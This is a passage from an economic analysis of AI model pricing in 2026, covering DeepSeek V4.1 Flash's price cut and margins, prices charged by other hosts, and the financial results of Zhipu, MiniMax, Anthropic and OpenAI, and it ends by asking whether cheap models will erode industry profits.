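- 266 billion uncached tokens at $0.15 per million: $39,900
- 168 billion output tokens at $0.60 per million: $100,800

The total is $141,726, which would have left a gross margin of 39% even with the older model and chips. V4.1 Flash uses less than half as many active parameters per token as V3 and R1, which should raise the margin. But agents now send much longer texts, and renting chips may cost more than it did in early 2025, both of which could lower it.

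The price cut also looks affordable given the savings from the new design. When DeepSeek announced the prices, it wrote, "We're passing the savings on to you", but gave no figures for its costs. The next table assumes that DeepSeek had a 50% margin on every type of token before the cut, and that costs rise and fall with the main resource each type uses, which is HBM for cached input and active parameters for the other two.

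| Type of token | Change in resource use | Price cut | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | −75% | 57% | 50% | 71% |
| Uncached input | −38% | 32% | 50% | 55% |
| Output | +23% | 9% | 50% | 32% |

On these assumptions, DeepSeek kept part of the savings on input and gave up margin on output. The estimate for output is probably too low, because it leaves out DeepSeek's other savings.

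Evidence from December supports the same conclusion. Two Chinese reports, by 大G看科技 and 赵, put the revenue from each Huawei Ascend card at 118 yuan (about $17) an hour. DeepSeek's published speeds make that figure plausible. At full load and off-peak prices, a card that processes input would earn about $24 an hour, $14 from new tokens and $10 from cached ones.

If a card cost $5 an hour to own and run, revenue of $17 an hour would leave a gross margin of 71%. DeepSeek would still break even if revenue fell to 30% of that. The $5 is a guess, and the speeds come from cache-heavy traffic, so customers who send mostly new text would bring in a different amount. The calculation also excludes the storage cluster and free users of DeepSeek's app.

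### What other hosts charged

Other companies that host V4.1 Flash don't have to recover the cost of developing it, so their prices should be closer to the cost of serving the model. On 8 October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers, including DeepSeek. Thirteen offers were cheaper than DeepSeek's off-peak rate for uncached input, and nine of these were also cheaper for output.

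The table shows some of these prices in dollars per million tokens, with the cost of the agent job in cents.

| Provider | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Agent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | $0.01 | $0.023 | $0.424 | 14.9¢ |
| DeepInfra | $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | 15.0¢ |
| StreamLake | $0.003 | $0.144 | $0.576 | 15.8¢ |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 16.4¢ |
| InferenceNet | $0.015 | $0.045 | $0.30 | 19.5¢ |
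| GMICloud | $0.004 | $0.18 | $0.72 | 20.0¢ |
| Relace | $0.01 | $0.018 | $1.00 | 20.4¢ |
| Decart | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | 23.4¢ |
| Baidu | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 32.7¢ |
| Alibaba | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 55.5¢ |

DeepInfra's prices are the best sign that DeepSeek's were sustainable. DeepInfra charged 7% less than DeepSeek for uncached input, 30% less for output, and only slightly more for cached input. If a host without DeepSeek's scale could make money at those prices, DeepSeek probably could too.

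However, nobody outside DeepInfra knows whether it made money. A new host may sell at a loss to win customers. A host that has already paid for its chips can gain by selling idle time at almost any price, because an idle chip earns nothing, but such a low price would not pay for new chips when the old ones wear out.

Some hosts seem to have based their prices on DeepSeek's rather than on their own costs. For uncached input and output, GMICloud charged exactly 20% more than DeepSeek's off-peak rates, Novita 30%, Phala 40% and DigitalOcean 50%. StreamLake charged exactly 4% less. Baidu's three prices matched DeepSeek's peak rates. Such prices reflect what hosts thought customers would pay relative to DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence of what the model cost to run.

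Hosts also offer different versions of the model. ModelIndex.ai listed Decart and Sail Research with versions that store numbers in four bits, and many other hosts with eight-bit versions. A version that uses fewer bits takes up less memory and costs less to run, but it may give worse answers.

A host that charges less for uncached input can still cost more overall if its cached input price is high. Decart charged 40% less than DeepSeek for uncached input and 70% less for output, but the agent job cost 43% more there because Decart's cached input price was six times as high. None of the cheaper hosts charged less than DeepSeek for cached input, which is consistent with DeepSeek's advantage in storage. The headline price on the page combined Relace's input price of $0.018 with Decart's output price of $0.18, and no single company offered both.

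Prices also changed too quickly to be a good guide to costs. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) tracked the October version of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter:

| Date in November | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $0.006 | $0.50 |
| 13 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| 14 | $0.038 | $0.50 |
| 16 | $0.02 | $0.108 |
| 17 | $0.036 | $0.50 |

The input price rose 25-fold in four days and then fell by three-quarters overnight. Serving costs don't change that much so quickly, so promotions or OpenRouter's switching between hosts are better explanations. Over 88 days, overfeed.news counted 41 price changes for the July version of V4 Flash, whose input price ranged from $0.0051 to $0.44.

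### How long DeepSeek could sell at a loss

DeepSeek may not have needed its prices to cover its costs. It closed its first funding round in June and reportedly began a second, hoping to raise 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). 刘 also cited reports that DeepSeek could apply to go public as early as the end of 2026 and aimed to list in 2027.

That much money would pay for a very long price war. One DeepSeek cluster handled 155 trillion tokens a day in October. If customers paid off-peak prices for all of them, 97% of the tokens came from the cache, and the model wrote one output token for every 100 it read, DeepSeek would take in about $2.1 million a day, or $760 million a year. If it spent $1.50 for every dollar it took in, it would lose $380 million a year, and the new money would last more than 19 years.

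Training new models would use up the money much sooner. But the calculation shows that investors could fund below-cost prices for longer than any rival could safely wait for prices to rise.

Before a stock market listing, DeepSeek might want to keep prices low to show investors fast growth. But it would also have to publish audited accounts, and a high valuation is harder to justify for a company that loses money on every sale. DeepSeek raised prices in August while demand for V4 Flash was growing fast, which suggests that it was not simply keeping prices low to gain market share.

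### Zhipu and MiniMax before the cut

Zhipu and MiniMax published their first half-year results as listed companies in late August, two weeks before DeepSeek's cut. The table shows how much room they had to lower prices, using figures from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and 卜 (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

| January to June 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
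|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin, a year earlier | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2,131 million yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2,072 million yuan | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 million yuan | $293 million |

The adjusted losses leave out share-based pay and some other non-cash items. Both adjusted losses grew over the year, although the unadjusted losses shrank.

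Zhipu's gross margin nearly halved as its revenue shifted to lower-margin services, not because of a price war. A year earlier, most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. By the first half of 2026, 86.5% came from its API and related services, where the margin had risen from −0.4% to 24.6%. The margin on installations also fell, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

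The API margin improved because Zhipu roughly doubled its average API price from the start of the year while the cost of running its models fell by about 80% per token. Together, these would reduce the ratio of cost to price to about a tenth of its earlier level. The half-year margin of 24.6% includes the early months, when costs were higher, so Zhipu's margin by late summer may have been well above that.

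At its reported margin, Zhipu would have lost all the gross profit on its API if it had cut prices by a quarter without lowering its costs. A cut of only 18% would have erased MiniMax's gross profit. To match DeepSeek's cut without selling at a loss, either company would have needed similar cost savings.

The companies also needed their gross profit to pay for research. Zhipu's first-half gross profit was about 250 million yuan, enough to cover 12% of its research and development spending. But its sales were growing quickly, and Huxiu calculated that its cloud platform took in about 900 million yuan in August alone, almost as much as the whole company had in the first half. Six months at that level would bring in 5.4 billion yuan, and Zhipu would need a gross margin of about 40% to cover research at the first-half rate. If it had to cut prices by 20% and its costs stayed at the first-half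 level, its gross margin would drop to 6%.

MiniMax's revenue was also growing quickly. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) put it at an annualised $800 million in August, or about $67 million a month, more than three times the monthly average in the first half. Higher usage therefore more than made up for the company's June price cut, at least in revenue.

Both companies could afford losses for a while. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion in July, enough to cover its adjusted losses at the first-half rate for almost seven years. The two companies' annual results, which Hong Kong's listing rules require by the end of March 2027, will show whether the autumn's prices reduced their margins.

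### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic published its July to September results when it updated the documents for its planned stock market listing. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, from $11.56 billion in the previous three months. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

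Anthropic mainly blamed two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and it booked $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charges had nothing to do with serving customers.

Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, Anthropic still made an operating profit, but its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of that fall to the short-term capacity. Operating margin also subtracts research and sales costs, so it is lower than gross margin.

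Anthropic reported that price reductions on new models and discounts in customers' contracts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Higher usage added ten times that amount. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. But some of them would have used less or gone elsewhere, so the actual effect of the cuts was smaller.

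The price of capacity may well have mattered more. If the short-term machines cost 14% more than long-term ones would have, the extra expense was also about $600 million. Anthropic called the difference significant but gave no percentage. Its margin fell only four points, so if the premium was large, savings elsewhere must have offset part of these two pressures.

DeepSeek's September price cut can explain very little of the July to September results, because only 20 days of the quarter came after V4.1 Flash's release. Only nine days came after Anthropic cut the price of Opus, and its 90% cut to Haiku's price took effect in October. The October to December results will be the first to cover a full quarter at the new prices.

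Slower growth is also weak evidence of competition from cheap models. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the one before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives other reasons: users disliked recent versions of Opus, Fable's data retention rules put some people off, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also argue that usage drops in summer.

Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin suggest that the company had more room to cut prices than the Chinese companies did. The AI Tool Briefing blog post *Anthropic's $965B IPO* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on running its models had risen from about 38% to more than 70%. If the margin on Opus was 70%, September's 20% price cut would have lowered it to 62.5%, assuming costs stayed the same. The estimate is secondhand, and the margin on any particular model may differ from Anthropic's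 average.

### OpenAI's margin on small models

The Information reported in December 2025, before the price war, that OpenAI's compute margin had risen from 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. Compute margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models for paying users.

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July. If its costs fell only by the roughly 30% that its published efficiency gains explain, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin above 71% on Luna at the launch price to avoid selling it at a loss after the cut. OpenAI also had savings it didn't quantify, so the true threshold was lower.

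To keep the same margin after Luna's second price cut in September, OpenAI would have had to more than halve its costs in less than two months. The new model may have been much cheaper to run, but OpenAI probably lost some margin on Luna. The effect on OpenAI as a whole depends on how much of its revenue comes from Luna, which it has not disclosed.

### Cloud companies and software firms

A cloud company can earn money from cheap models without developing any. Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, to 702 million yuan, mainly because it bought more computing services. Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud business reached about $121 billion, so Google earns money when Anthropic wins customers, even though the two companies compete for them.

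Lower token prices hurt suppliers of computing capacity only if model companies buy less of it or can't pay for it. Cloud companies that host V4.1 Flash face the same pressure on margins as other sellers of the model, but they can also sell customers storage, databases and other services.

Software companies that buy tokens gain more directly. Suppose one charges $20 a month per user and spends $6 on tokens and $2 on other direct costs, for a gross margin of 60%. If token prices fall by a third, it spends $4 on tokens and its margin rises to 70%. Whether it keeps the gain depends on its competitors, which get the same saving. If they all lower their prices by $2, users get the benefit, and each company's gross profit stays at $12 per user.

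Some customers had been spending enough on AI for lower prices to matter. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

### Whether cheap models will erode profits

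People who think model access is becoming a commodity expect Rogers to be right. Sellers of a commodity can't charge more than their competitors because customers see no difference between the products. V4.1 Flash, which appears on 31 price lists, is already close to being a commodity because customers can often switch hosts by changing an address and a model name. Developers of different small models also charge similar prices, as Luna, Haiku and Muse Ember did by November. An analysis cited by 东方财富网 concluded in September that low prices were no longer one company's advantage because the whole industry now offered them.

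If the price cuts spread to larger models, prices will settle near the serving cost of the most efficient providers, and nobody will earn enough to pay for research. DeepSeek's open weights make that more likely, because they let hosts compete without paying for research. The best evidence against this view is that Zhipu doubled its average API price in 2026 while its usage grew, so customers evidently cared about more than price.

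PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that open-weight models may catch up on benchmarks without replacing the support and connections to other software that keep big customers loyal. By the end of September, Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that each spent over $1 million a year. Many of them have built Claude into their daily work and would have to test and retrain before leaving.

A more optimistic view is that usage grows faster than prices fall. Zhipu's platform processed more than 40 times as many tokens in late August as at the start of the year. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Rijo, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. With growth like that, the 1.5 or 2.5 times the volume needed to make up for a price cut looks easy to reach.

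But Zhipu's usage grew while its average price was rising, so low prices can't have been the main cause of the growth. Better models and the spread of coding agents are more likely causes. This weakens the case for cutting prices, because a company whose usage would have grown anyway loses revenue by cutting them.

Growth can also reduce margins when chips are scarce. Anthropic had to rent expensive capacity at short notice to serve its new customers, so its costs per token rose while its prices fell. The optimistic view applies best to a company that already has spare capacity or a design like V4.1 Flash's, which serves more users with the same chips.

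Anthropic's revenue supports the argument that the price cuts affect only the cheapest models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of it came from models no more than six months old. Customers were paying for recent improvements, and few were drawn to older models by their low prices. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, made a similar argument on 31 August. He expected the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, while models that could do new kinds of work would keep their pricing power (吕, 2026, *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*).

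Suppose a company earns $90 in revenue from large models at a 60% margin and $10 from small ones at 30%, for an overall margin of 57%. If it halves the price of the small models and nothing else changes, the small models lose money, but the overall margin falls only to 55%. If it also cuts the price of the large models by 20%, the overall margin falls to 44%. The 20% cut to Opus may therefore have reduced Anthropic's margin more than the 90% cut to Haiku.

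The main weakness of relying on new abilities for profit is that a lead doesn't last. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, and by November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had all cut prices on models well above the cheapest tier. A company has to keep paying for research to stay ahead, and Zhipu and MiniMax were each spending more than twice their revenue on it.

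Long contracts for computing capacity make a fall in prices more dangerous. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments come to about $45 billion a year, while annual revenue at the third-quarter rate was $68 billion. If prices fell by a third and usage stopped growing, revenue would also be about $45 billion, and Anthropic would have nothing left for staff or other costs.
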